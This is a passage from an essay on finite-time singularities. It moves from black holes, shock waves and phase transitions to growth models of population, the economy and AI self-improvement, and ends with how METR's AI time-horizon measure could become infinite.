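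The cure is to use a different time coordinate. In the early 1920s, Paul Painlevé and Allvar Gullstrand each wrote the solution in a form whose time coordinate agrees with clocks that fall freely from far away. The distance formula becomes

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r)c²dT² + 2√(r_s/r) c dT dr + dr² + r²dΩ²

where T is the new time, c is the speed of light and dΩ covers the directions around the center. Nothing in this formula is infinite at r = r_s. A falling clock passes that radius, now called the horizon, and reaches the center after a further (2/3)r_s/c. This is about 6.6 microseconds for a black hole with the mass of the sun, and about half a minute for the one at the center of the Milky Way.

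The new formula still diverges at r = 0, and no change of coordinates can remove that divergence. One measure of how strongly space and time curve, 12r_s²/r⁶, has the same value in every coordinate system, and it is infinite at the center but finite at the horizon.

Physicists took a long time to recognize that the infinity at a black hole's horizon was an artifact. Painlevé and Gullstrand had the right formula but didn't draw that conclusion from it, and Georges Lemaître reached it only in the early 1930s.

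The event horizon still matters, because nothing that crosses it can return. Something important can happen at an infinity even when the infinity comes from the choice of coordinates. The same caution applies to measures of AI such as the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete.

### The center of a black hole

Physicists still don't know what the infinity at the center of a collapsed star means. For years they had reason to dismiss it as a product of assuming that the star was perfectly round. All the matter in such a star would reach one point at the same moment, but the pieces of an uneven star might miss one another. Evgeny Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov argued in 1963 that typical collapses produce no singularity.

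In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that a star need not be round to form a singularity. Once gravity in some region is strong enough that even light sent outward is squeezed together, some light rays must come to an end after a finite distance. The proof assumes that matter has the usual attractive gravity and that the past determines the future. Lifshitz and Khalatnikov later gave up their claim.

However, a light ray coming to an end is not quite the same as infinite curvature. In 2023 Roy Kerr, who discovered the solution for rotating black holes, argued that physicists had been wrong to treat the first as proof of the second. The theorem's assumption about gravity can also fail for quantum fields. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, quantum effects on gravity should become important at about 10⁻²² meters from the center, if not farther out. That distance is far smaller than a proton.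 Most physicists expect these effects to cut off the infinity, as Planck's constant h did for radiation. But there is no agreed quantum theory of gravity with which to calculate the cut-off, and an observer inside the black hole couldn't send observations back out.

### Infinities that mark a real event

In a simple example, particles are spread along a 100-meter line. The one at the back moves forward at 10 meters per second, the one at the front stands still, and speeds decrease evenly in between. If each particle keeps its speed, all the others reach the front one after exactly 10 seconds. The speed there then drops from 10 meters per second to zero over zero distance.

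Burgers' equation is a simplified model of a gas in which this happens. Without viscosity it is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0

where u is the speed at position x. Let A be the steepness of the drop in speed. The equation implies that dA/dt = A², which is the growth equation from the first section with r = 2 and k = 1. Here A starts at 0.1 per second, so t* is 1/0.1, or 10 seconds.

Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, stops the steepening. For a viscosity ν and a total drop in speed of Δu, the maximum steepness settles at (Δu)²/(8ν). With the viscosity of air, this is about 830,000 per second, more than eight million times the starting value. The hyperbola is accurate for almost all of that growth, because viscosity starts to limit the steepening only about a microsecond before t*. The result is a shock wave, a very thin layer across which the speed drops sharply. Strong shock waves in air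 are a few ten-thousandths of a millimeter thick.

A forecaster who used the equation without viscosity would have predicted the date almost exactly, and would have been right that something abrupt happens then and wrong only about the infinity. The equation alone doesn't determine what happens after t*, because continuing it unchanged can give three different speeds at the same place. To follow the shock, physicists also require that momentum be conserved, and find that the shock moves at the average of the speeds on either side, which is 5 meters per second in this case.

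Such events are common. *From Navier-Stokes millennium-prize problem to soft matter computing* (2022) gives several household examples, including a hanging drop pinching off. Sornette and Cauwels complain that economists, who require a model to have a solution at every time, automatically discard models with a finite-time singularity. In their own method for predicting the end of financial bubbles, the breakdown is the most important information the model provides. The shock wave is a good example of their point. But their supporting list mixes breaking materials, where the meaning of the infinity is clear, with collapsing stars, where it is disputed.

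Another item on the list is Euler's disc, a heavy version of a coin spinning on a table. As the disc settles, it wobbles faster and faster, and its rattle rises in pitch. In the equations, the wobbling becomes infinitely fast at a definite time. The real disc stops at about that time. Somebody who knew only the curve might have predicted the time correctly, but would have been unlikely to guess that the disc would stop.

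The most carefully studied infinities of this kind occur at phase transitions. Iron loses its permanent magnetism at about 770 °C. As it cools toward that temperature from above, it responds more and more strongly to a weak magnetic field, and in the theory the response becomes infinite at the transition. The theory calculates this response from a sum over all possible arrangements of the atomic magnets. If there are finitely many atoms, and each can point in finitely many directions, the sum has finitely many terms, all of them smooth, and the response must be finite. The theory therefore predicts an infinite response only for an infinite piece of iron.

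Theorists know how the infinity emerges in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. In two dimensions, doubling the side of the grid makes the peak response about 3.4 times as high and halves the range of temperatures over which the peak is rounded off. A cube of iron one centimeter across has about 40 million atoms along each side. Its size rounds off the peak over much less than a millionth of a degree, by the corresponding rule for three dimensions, so the cube can be treated as infinite for most purposes.

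Experiments near a transition can still overturn an infinity. Liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at about 2.17 degrees above absolute zero, and its heat capacity rises sharply there. Around 1960, measurements to within about a millionth of a degree of the transition fitted a curve that goes to infinity. Getting much closer was hard on Earth because the liquid's weight makes the pressure, and so the transition temperature, slightly different at the top and bottom of the sample. In 1992, John Lipa's group at Stanford flew a sample on the Space Shuttle and measured to within a few billionths of a degree. The best fit to the new data has a finite peak, but the experiment didn't reach the top, so the peak's finite height is inferred from a slight bend in the curve.

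### Can an infinite limit explain a finite thing?

Oddly, a theory about an infinitely large piece of iron explains what happens to a small one. Philosophers of physics disagree about what the infinity contributes to the explanation.

Robert Batterman thinks some explanations need the infinity. In "Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops" (2005), he considers why the neck of a drop takes on the same shape just before it breaks, regardless of the nozzle or the drop's starting shape. Following every molecule in one drop would predict that drop's shape but would not explain why other drops look the same. The continuous equations explain this because the details of the nozzle and the starting shape stop mattering as the equations approach their singularity. Batterman says something similar about phase transitions, where very different materials follow the same mathematical laws.

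Jeremy Butterfield replies in "Less Is Different" (2011) that the behavior to be explained already appears in large finite systems, before anyone takes the limit. The infinite system is easier to calculate with and has a perfectly sharp transition, but physicists are entitled to use it because large finite systems behave much like it.

John Norton's "Approximation and Idealization" (2012) distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the real system, from an idealization, which is a second, imaginary system that stands in for it. The paper warns that the two can differ when a limit is taken, and that sometimes no system exists at the limit. For example, as a ball of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The imaginary object at the end of the process seems to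 be an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is exactly 2.

In the population formula, the growth rate multiplied by the years left until the predicted infinity is always 0.99, which was a reasonable approximation for centuries. But there doesn't seem to be even an imaginary world of infinitely many people whose birth rate or food supply one could examine to learn about ours.

Butterfield's view seems more useful to a forecaster than Batterman's. Batterman may be right that the singularity explains why all drops break alike, but a forecaster is studying a single world and wants to know whether it gets near the singularity before something else takes over. For the grid of magnets, theorists can calculate how close a finite system comes. To make the same calculation for growth, a forecaster would need an equation that includes the cut-off.

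### What told the cases apart

The infinities look similar in the equations. The table lists what settled the meaning of each one, and whether physicists could have worked it out from the equation that contained the infinity.

| Divergence | What settled it | Could the equation alone have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the speed of sound | The fuller equations of airflow, and flight past Mach 1 | No, but the terms dropped in deriving it show where it fails |
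| Energy of radiation | Measurements, then Planck's theory | No, because h is missing from it |
| Schwarzschild horizon | Another choice of coordinates | Yes |
| Center of a black hole | Nothing yet | Only that the coordinates are not to blame |
| Steepness in Burgers' equation | Adding viscosity | No, but the size of the viscosity was known |
| Heat capacity of helium | Measurements closer to the transition | No |

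Changing the variables is the easiest of these tests and needs no new data. But it can remove only infinities caused by the choice of variables, and most of those in the table have other causes. For those, physicists needed either a theory that included the missing effect or measurements from the region where the old equation was in doubt.

A good fit over a long range is not enough to show that an infinity is real. The early helium data fitted an infinity over several powers of ten in distance from the transition, but the infinity probably wasn't there. We can trust the date in the Burgers example because we know how small the viscosity of air is. From the curve alone, we couldn't rule out a stronger kind of friction that sets in after five seconds.

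### How far the analogy goes

Prandtl and Glauert's rule simplifies the full equations of airflow, which aerodynamicists already had, so they could list what the rule left out and estimate when it would matter. Von Foerster and his colleagues had no fuller equation of human population behind their formula, only a hypothesis about cooperation and 24 population estimates, so they had no list of neglected terms to check. Forecasters of economic output and AI progress are mostly in the same position. They can name possible limits, such as an energy shortage or the time experiments take, but they seldom know the size of these effects as well as physicists know the viscosity of air.

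Physicists can also repeat their experiments. A tap drips thousands of times a day, and a laboratory can heat and cool the same magnet through its transition again and again. An experimenter can raise and lower speed or temperature, but a growth forecast diverges in time, which runs once and in one direction. This makes it risky to apply the mathematics of phase transitions to whole societies, as Johansen and Sornette do. People, unlike atoms, can also learn of a forecast and act on it, as governments do when they intervene to stop hyperinflation.

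The physical cases, like the past forecasts, can't be used to estimate a base rate. They come mostly from textbooks and famous disputes, which tend to cover infinities that had an instructive outcome.

The closest physical counterpart to a growth forecast is probably the Rayleigh-Jeans law, if we imagine that nobody had yet measured high-frequency radiation. The law would have been accurate wherever anyone had tested it. Physicists would have known that something was missing because the law predicts infinite total energy, but they could not have calculated the frequency at which it would start to fail.

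## First check: which assumption produces the infinity

When a growth model reaches infinity, at least one of its assumptions is responsible. Modelers can find out which by changing the assumptions one at a time and seeing when the singularity disappears. Sometimes the assumption responsible is a claim about the world, such as that larger populations grow faster. Often it is something nobody argued for, such as the algebraic form of an equation or a feedback loop with no delay.

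### The integral test

Suppose the speed of growth depends only on the current size,

dA/dt = f(A)

and f is positive at every size from the starting size A₀ upward, so that growth never stalls. Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times gives the wait until A is infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, the model has a singularity, and the integral gives its date. Otherwise, A stays finite on every date, however fast it grows.

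For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which matches the date we found in the first section by following the reciprocal of A. For f(A) = A, the integral grows as the natural logarithm of A, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity. For f(A) = A log A, it grows as log(log A), which also has no upper limit but increases extremely slowly. When A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, log(log A) is only about 5.4.

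Growth at the speed A log A is superexponential because its percentage rate, log A, keeps rising. The table compares the three cases for a quantity that starts at 2 and first doubles after one year.

| Speed of growth | First four doublings (years) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 1,000 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 1,000 | infinite |
| A log A | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | 3.46 | 9.97 | infinite |
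| A² | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a million doublings take only about 20 years. There is still no singularity, because the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

This matters for reading AI forecasts, because some define a singularity by faster and faster doublings. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' research taste, their skill at choosing which experiments to run. Its estimate raises the share of simulations in one forecasting model that produce a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. The middle row of the table also fits that definition, so the definition doesn't by itself imply an infinity.

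*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, suggests how A log A could arise in practice. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues there are to learn from, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kendiukhov's variant in which AI never reaches infinity has the same form. But a slightly different form, such as A(log A)² or A^1.001, does pass the test for a singularity.

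The integral runs over every size up to infinity, and nobody has data for most of them. If f(A) is A² up to a trillion and a trillion times A beyond that, the history up to a trillion matches the hyperbola's, but there is no singularity. When von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve, the world had fewer than three billion people, so everything the formula implied about larger populations came from its algebraic form. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one also assumes a form for f. An analyst should therefore ask why the same form would hold at sizes nobody has observed.

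### When growth comes in steps

The equation dA/dt = f(A) also assumes that every gain immediately starts producing further gains. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, examine what happens without this assumption. They model innovation as the combination of things that already exist. With M things there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations, and if longer combinations are less likely to succeed, the number of new things in each step is roughly proportional to e^(bM), where b depends on the success rate. In continuous time this becomes

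dM/dt = νe^(bM)

where ν sets the pace. The integral of e^(−bM) is finite, so the continuous model has a singularity. In the stepwise model each step adds a finite number to a finite number. After any number of steps M is still finite, although it may be enormous. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity comes from the continuous limit.

They illustrate this with a list of 27 milestones in the history of the universe, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The continuous model, fitted to the rate at which milestones occur, has a singularity in about 2058. The stepwise model predicts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, so the second comes after the supposed singularity. They conclude that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the stepwise model.

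Their conclusion is correct if every step takes the same time. But in the milestone forecast, each step lasts until the next milestone, and the fitted rate of milestones rises by 51% at every step. The waits therefore shrink by about a third each time, from 45 years to 30, 20, 13 and so on, and add up to about 133 years. Since the calculation starts in 1970, it still predicts infinitely many milestones by about 2103, 45 years later than it would without the steps.

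### Generation time

Ord works out when a stepwise process has a singularity. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times taken by successive trips around the feedback loop, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be the sizes reached after each. He calls the time for one trip the generation time. In AI research, it might be the time one system needs to help design and train its successor. The process has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

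- the generation times add up to a finite total
- A eventually passes every finite level.

If the trip times add up to infinity, A can complete only finitely many trips before any given date, so its total gain by then is finite. If they add up to a finite number, A completes every trip within that total time and has passed every level by then.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years and every trip multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink toward zero, yet A becomes infinite after about 101 years. Whether there is a singularity depends far more on how quickly the trips shorten than on how much each one adds.

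For the same reason, a falling doubling time is not enough to produce a singularity. If every trip takes six months and each multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time can fall toward zero, but there is no singularity because the generation time stays at six months.

Solomonoff's 1985 idea shows how the generation time can produce the infinity. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they design, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The infinity comes from assuming that faster thinking shortens every step, including building the chips. If a doubling can never take less than a month, the computers are 64 times as fast after four years as they were at the start. From then on their speed doubles every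 month, which is exponential growth by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

A delay also prevents a singularity when improvements arrive continuously, as they arguably do in reality, rather than in generations. Ord models this with an equation in which growth at each moment depends on the size of A some fixed time earlier. Over any period equal in length to the delay, the speed of growth depends only on past sizes, which were all finite, so A is still finite at the end of the period.

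A more serious difficulty is that AI research contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. By Ord's estimates, designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same, which would count against the argument that they matter most. His expectation is plausible, but it is a judgment about AI engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

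The theorem also doesn't rule out very fast growth. Roodman's toy economy has no singularity when it grows in steps, but its output starts at 1 and passes ten trillion in the fifth generation. For most practical purposes, that may be as drastic as a singularity. The theorem does rule out treating t* as a date by which output will have reached every level.

A continuous equation is a good approximation while the doubling time is much longer than the generation time. The feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 meters away rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and treating it as continuous usually causes no problems. The approximation becomes unreliable once the two times are similar. The 1960 population formula reached this point in about 1977, when it first predicted that the population would double within 25 years, or roughly one generation.

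### Technology from outside the model

A singularity also requires complete feedback. Bellina and colleagues apply their combination rule to US patents, which combine technologies that the patent office labels with codes. The number of possible combinations explodes as before, but patents have grown only exponentially because the number of codes grew roughly linearly. In this model, patents do not add to the supply of codes, so there is no singularity.

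Robert Solow's growth model, which economists have taught since the 1950s, stays finite for a similar reason. Output depends on capital, labor and technology, and people invest a fixed share of it in new capital. A common version is

Y = K^(1/3) × (AL)^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is technology. Labor and technology each grow at a constant rate that the model takes as given. Capital has diminishing returns, since doubling it alone raises output by only 26%. If capital grows eight times as large relative to AL, investment adds to it at only a quarter of the former percentage rate. Capital therefore cannot run away from labor and technology, and in the long run it grows at their combined rate. With 1% growth in each, output grows at 2%. Saving more speeds growth up for a while but leaves the long-run rate at 2%.

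The model economy has no singularity because nothing in it can affect how fast technology improves. Roodman points out that this is an odd description of history, since richer societies spend more on research. In his toy economy, which invests output in technology as well as everything else, growth accelerates from one generation to the next.

But letting output pay for research does not guarantee a singularity. Suppose that ideas get harder to find, so that each time technology doubles, the same percentage improvement costs 2^β times as much research. Let α be the share of production that comes from inputs which output can buy more of, apart from technology. Put both into the equations, with output equal to AK^α and fixed shares of output going to research and to the other inputs. The inputs K then end up proportional to A^β, and technology follows the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with

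r = 2 − β(1 − α).

When output can buy more of every input, α is 1 and r is 2, no matter how fast ideas get harder to find. A larger β only delays the infinity. If the inputs are growing at 3% a year, t* is 33 years away for β = 1 and 133 years away for β = 4.

When output can buy only capital, α is about 1/3, and the result depends heavily on β. Roodman recalculates an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on US data for 1930 to 2015, and gets a β of 4.0. That makes r about −0.7, so growth slows down. With this β, a singularity requires an α above 3/4.

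The infinity therefore depends on whether more output can increase the supply of labor, as it did when more food meant more people and might do again if machines take over people's work. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labor. In the formula above, this substitution adds labor's share of production to α.

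Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of explosion that automation could cause. The labels Type I and Type II, which the first section took from Trammell and Korinek, come from this paper. Suppose machines can do all the work of producing goods, but technology still improves at a fixed 2% a year regardless of output. Output is then AK, and capital grows at a percentage rate proportional to A. If capital is growing at 5% a year today, it will grow at 10% in 35 years and at 20% in 70. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date, which makes this a Type I explosion. If output also funds improvements in technology, technology becomes part of the feedback loop, r becomes 2, and output reaches infinity at a definite date, which makes this a Type II explosion.

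Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. This fits the formula, in which easier research cannot overcome a large β as long as most production still depends on a fixed number of people.

### When AI does the research

Most recent models of AI improving itself leave out the wider economy and study a smaller loop. They start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

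dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by 41%. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones's model has steady growth only because the number of researchers keeps growing. If that number grows at n percent a year, technology grows at λn/β percent.

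Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labor a given amount of computing power supplies. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers is L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

An exponent of 1 alone would give growth at a constant percentage rate. The model adds λ to account for the extra AI researchers that better software makes available, and subtracts β because each improvement makes the next one harder. With fixed computing power, there is a singularity if λ is larger than β.

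*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens efficiency gains to population growth for AI labor. It shows that if AI systems become more capable without becoming cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and exponential growth cannot continue. If people still have to do some essential part of the research, they eventually limit growth instead.

Estimates of the exponent vary widely. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues took λ as 1 and found a β of 3.1. This is lower than Roodman's 4.0 because they measured research by how many skilled workers the spending could hire. For AI software, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, since historical data show how much software improved as research effort grew but seldom allow separate estimates of λ and β. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence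 explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The table converts these figures into exponents, taking λ as 1.

| Estimate | λ/β | β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | 3.1 | −1.1 | No |
| AI software, low | 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | No |
| AI software, central | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | Yes |
| AI software, high | 3.6 | 0.28 | 1.72 | Yes |

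The central estimate for software is above the threshold, but the range includes values well below it. Even knowing the ratio λ/β exactly would not be enough to calculate the date of the singularity. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate multiplied by the time left is 1/(r − 1), which here equals 1/(λ − β). With a ratio of 1.2, this product is 6 if λ is 1 and 12 if λ is 0.5. If software efficiency is growing 100% a year when AI takes over the research, the singularity is therefore six years away in the first case and twelve in the second.

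The equation also assumes that λ doesn't change with the number of researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing and combining their work, and these tools also have to improve.

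Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the tools keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers grows, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. Because of this third case, λ/β above 1 is necessary for an explosion in this model but no longer sufficient, and nobody has yet measured which case applies.

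Connecting the software loop to other industries makes a singularity easier to reach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both improvements that spread between fields of research and the extra research that a richer economy can afford. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. By Ord's theorem, a literal singularity would also require the time for a round of research to fall to zero within those six years. The simulation is therefore better evidence that growth could become very fast than that anything could become infinite.

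### Infinity before Christmas

Solow's joke about a quantity that exceeds any bound "before Christmas" comes from his criticism of a group of growth models developed in the 1980s. These models replaced diminishing returns to capital with constant returns, so that doubling capital (including skills and sometimes knowledge) doubles output. This allowed permanent growth without outside technology. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, pointed out that the returns have to be exactly constant. If they diminish slightly, growth fades away, and if they increase slightly, output reaches infinity in finite time.

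His example is an economy with output K^(1+h), where h is 0.05. Raising capital by 20% then raises output by a little over 21%, a difference from constant returns that economists might not even be able to detect. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, the integral test gives

t* = (K/Y)/(sh)

where K/Y is the ratio of capital to a year's output at the start. Solow takes the ratio as 1 and s as 0.1, which puts infinite output 200 years away for a country like France or Germany. These are convenient round numbers. They imply that capital is already growing at 10% a year, and with a more realistic ratio of 3 the wait is 600 years.

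His argument does not depend on the exact date. With his figures, h would have to be about 0.00001 to put the infinity a million years off, where it might seem harmless. A 20% rise in capital would then raise output by 20.0002%. He writes that expecting returns that close to constant means believing in the tooth fairy.

Solow claims in his main text that a rising growth rate is enough to make capital infinite in finite time. This is false, and A log A is a counterexample. In a footnote, he gives the correct condition, the integral test, and mentions that some functions with increasing returns do not produce a singularity.

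Roodman argues that reaching infinity isn't enough to discredit a model, though people often cite the joke as if it were, because steady growth also needs a special value. If output funds every input, including technology, growth almost always accelerates toward infinity or fades away. In the formula r = 2 − β(1 − α), steady growth requires β(1 − α) to equal exactly 1. With β at 4, α would have to be exactly 3/4, and a slightly higher or lower value would eventually lead to an explosion or a slowdown. Solow's model has steady growth because he assumed that technology grows at a steady rate.

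This reply is right about models in which output pays for everything, but it is somewhat unfair to Solow's. If his outside rate is 1.3% instead of 1%, output just grows a little faster. But his model doesn't explain why the rate should be constant. Jones's model does, and it works for any positive λ and β, but it needs the number of researchers to grow steadily. If that number follows the population, the model is hard to reconcile with US history. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew at a fairly stable average of 1.7%. A rising share of people working in research could have made up the difference, but that share cannot rise forever.

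An equation that predicts an infinity at t* must therefore fail somewhere before t*. It may still have been right about the past, and exponential growth isn't necessarily the right replacement. An r below 1, with growth gradually slowing, is no more of a coincidence than an r above 1.

Solow's second complaint about the new models also applies to many forecasts of AI progress. Suppose research produces a steady stream of innovations. If each one raises productivity by a fixed percentage, more research means permanently faster growth. If each adds a fixed amount, the percentage growth rate declines. Solow did not know which was correct, but he wrote that choosing the first without evidence is "no more than to assume the more powerful conclusion".

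Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, has since found that productivity in many countries and periods grew by a fixed amount each year, which is r = 0 in the growth equation. That amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If he is right, even the exponential growth in textbooks is too fast for the periods between those changes, and the long-run acceleration came from the changes, which his equation does not explain.

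## Second check: whether only the measure becomes infinite

Some infinities come from the unit used to measure progress. Odds are a simple example. If a machine succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p). The odds are 1 when the machine succeeds half the time and infinite when it always succeeds, because the formula then divides by zero.

Suppose a machine that sorts parcels gets half of them right today, and its success rate rises by five percentage points a year.

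| Years from now | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 75% | 3 |
| 8 | 90% | 9 |
| 9 | 95% | 19 |
| 9.8 | 99% | 99 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The success rate rises in a straight line, but the odds of success have a finite-time singularity. The odds plus 1 equal 20/(10 − t), where t is the number of years from now, which is the hyperbola for r = 2. The machine does stop making mistakes in year ten, but nothing about it becomes infinite.

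If the machine instead halved its mistakes every year, it would never reach 100%. Its odds would roughly double each year but stay finite. So a measure that can become infinite won't necessarily do so, and an analyst has to check whether the underlying quantity reaches the value at which it would.

### How the time horizon works

The same question arises for the time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

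METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts.) Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing stock trades takes eight. An AI system then attempts each task several times. It generally succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

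p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β is the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^β.

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third.

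The horizon measures the time people need for a task, not how long an AI system can work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How an ordinary system can have an infinite horizon

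A system that succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. Kwa and colleagues point out that this would be true of any AI that could do everything human experts can at the required success rate. They add that an infinite horizon would mean only that the system can complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, not that it is arbitrarily capable. A system exactly as good as the experts and one far better than them would both have infinite horizons.

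The next table shows how little has to change for the measure to approach infinity. It applies METR's formula to a system whose success rate on one-minute tasks stays at 90% as its curve flattens.

| Steepness β | Success on one-minute tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 18% | 39 minutes |
| 0.3 | 90% | 59% | 25 hours |
| 0.2 | 90% | 72% | 984 hours |
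| 0.1 | 90% | 83% | 58 million hours |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | infinite |

Between the last two rows, success on a day's work rises by seven percentage points, which may be a useful improvement but is not an infinite one. The choice of 50% as the threshold also matters a lot when the curve is flat. If a system's success rate is the same at every task length, its horizon is infinite at 51% and zero at 49%.

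Kwa and colleagues conclude that if AI ever matches experts on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because an exponential never reaches infinity. Some forecasts, including AI 2027, have cited this as a reason to expect superexponential growth. But the argument shows very little about how the horizon grows before it becomes infinite. Companies release AI systems one at a time, so the horizon could double at a steady pace for years and then jump to infinity with a single release.

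### Would the measured horizon diverge?

Researchers disagree about whether METR's measure would ever become infinite. One reason for doubt is that longer tasks give their designers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each hour of length adds a 1% risk that a task contains an error or ambiguity that makes it impossible. Half of 69-hour tasks would then be impossible, so even a perfect system would have a 50% horizon of 69 hours and an 80% horizon of 22 hours.

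This ceiling exists only if flaws become more common as tasks get longer. If 5% of tasks were impossible at every length, a perfect system would still have an infinite 50% horizon, but it would not reach 99% at any length. METR gives broken tasks as one of its reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. The ceiling would also rise or disappear if METR's staff repaired or removed bad tasks, or fit a curve that levels off below 100%.

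The other reason for doubt applies even if the tasks have no flaws. Any real system has some chance of making a fatal error, and a longer task gives it more time to make one. If the risk is 1% for each year of human work, success falls to 50% on tasks of 69 years, so the horizon is finite. But a system that gets better at catching its own mistakes as it works might do better. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the risks add up to less than 2%, so the system succeeds more than 98% of the time however long the task is. Whether the horizon can become infinite therefore depends on error rates in the later years of extremely long tasks, which nobody has measured.

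For a real set of tasks, a finite ceiling seems more likely, because no test of this size is free of flaws. The difference between a finite and an infinite horizon matters little in practice, because a system with a 69-year horizon could do half of the jobs of any length that an employer would realistically give to one person.

### When people are the yardstick

People fail at long tasks too. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half for their own human testers. They had expected about eight hours, and they think the measured figure is too low because their payment scheme encouraged testers to give up early on difficult tasks.

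Early in 2026, one analyst proposed measuring AI systems against these testers instead of a fixed success rate. The horizon is then the longest task length at which the AI is more reliable than the testers. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years.

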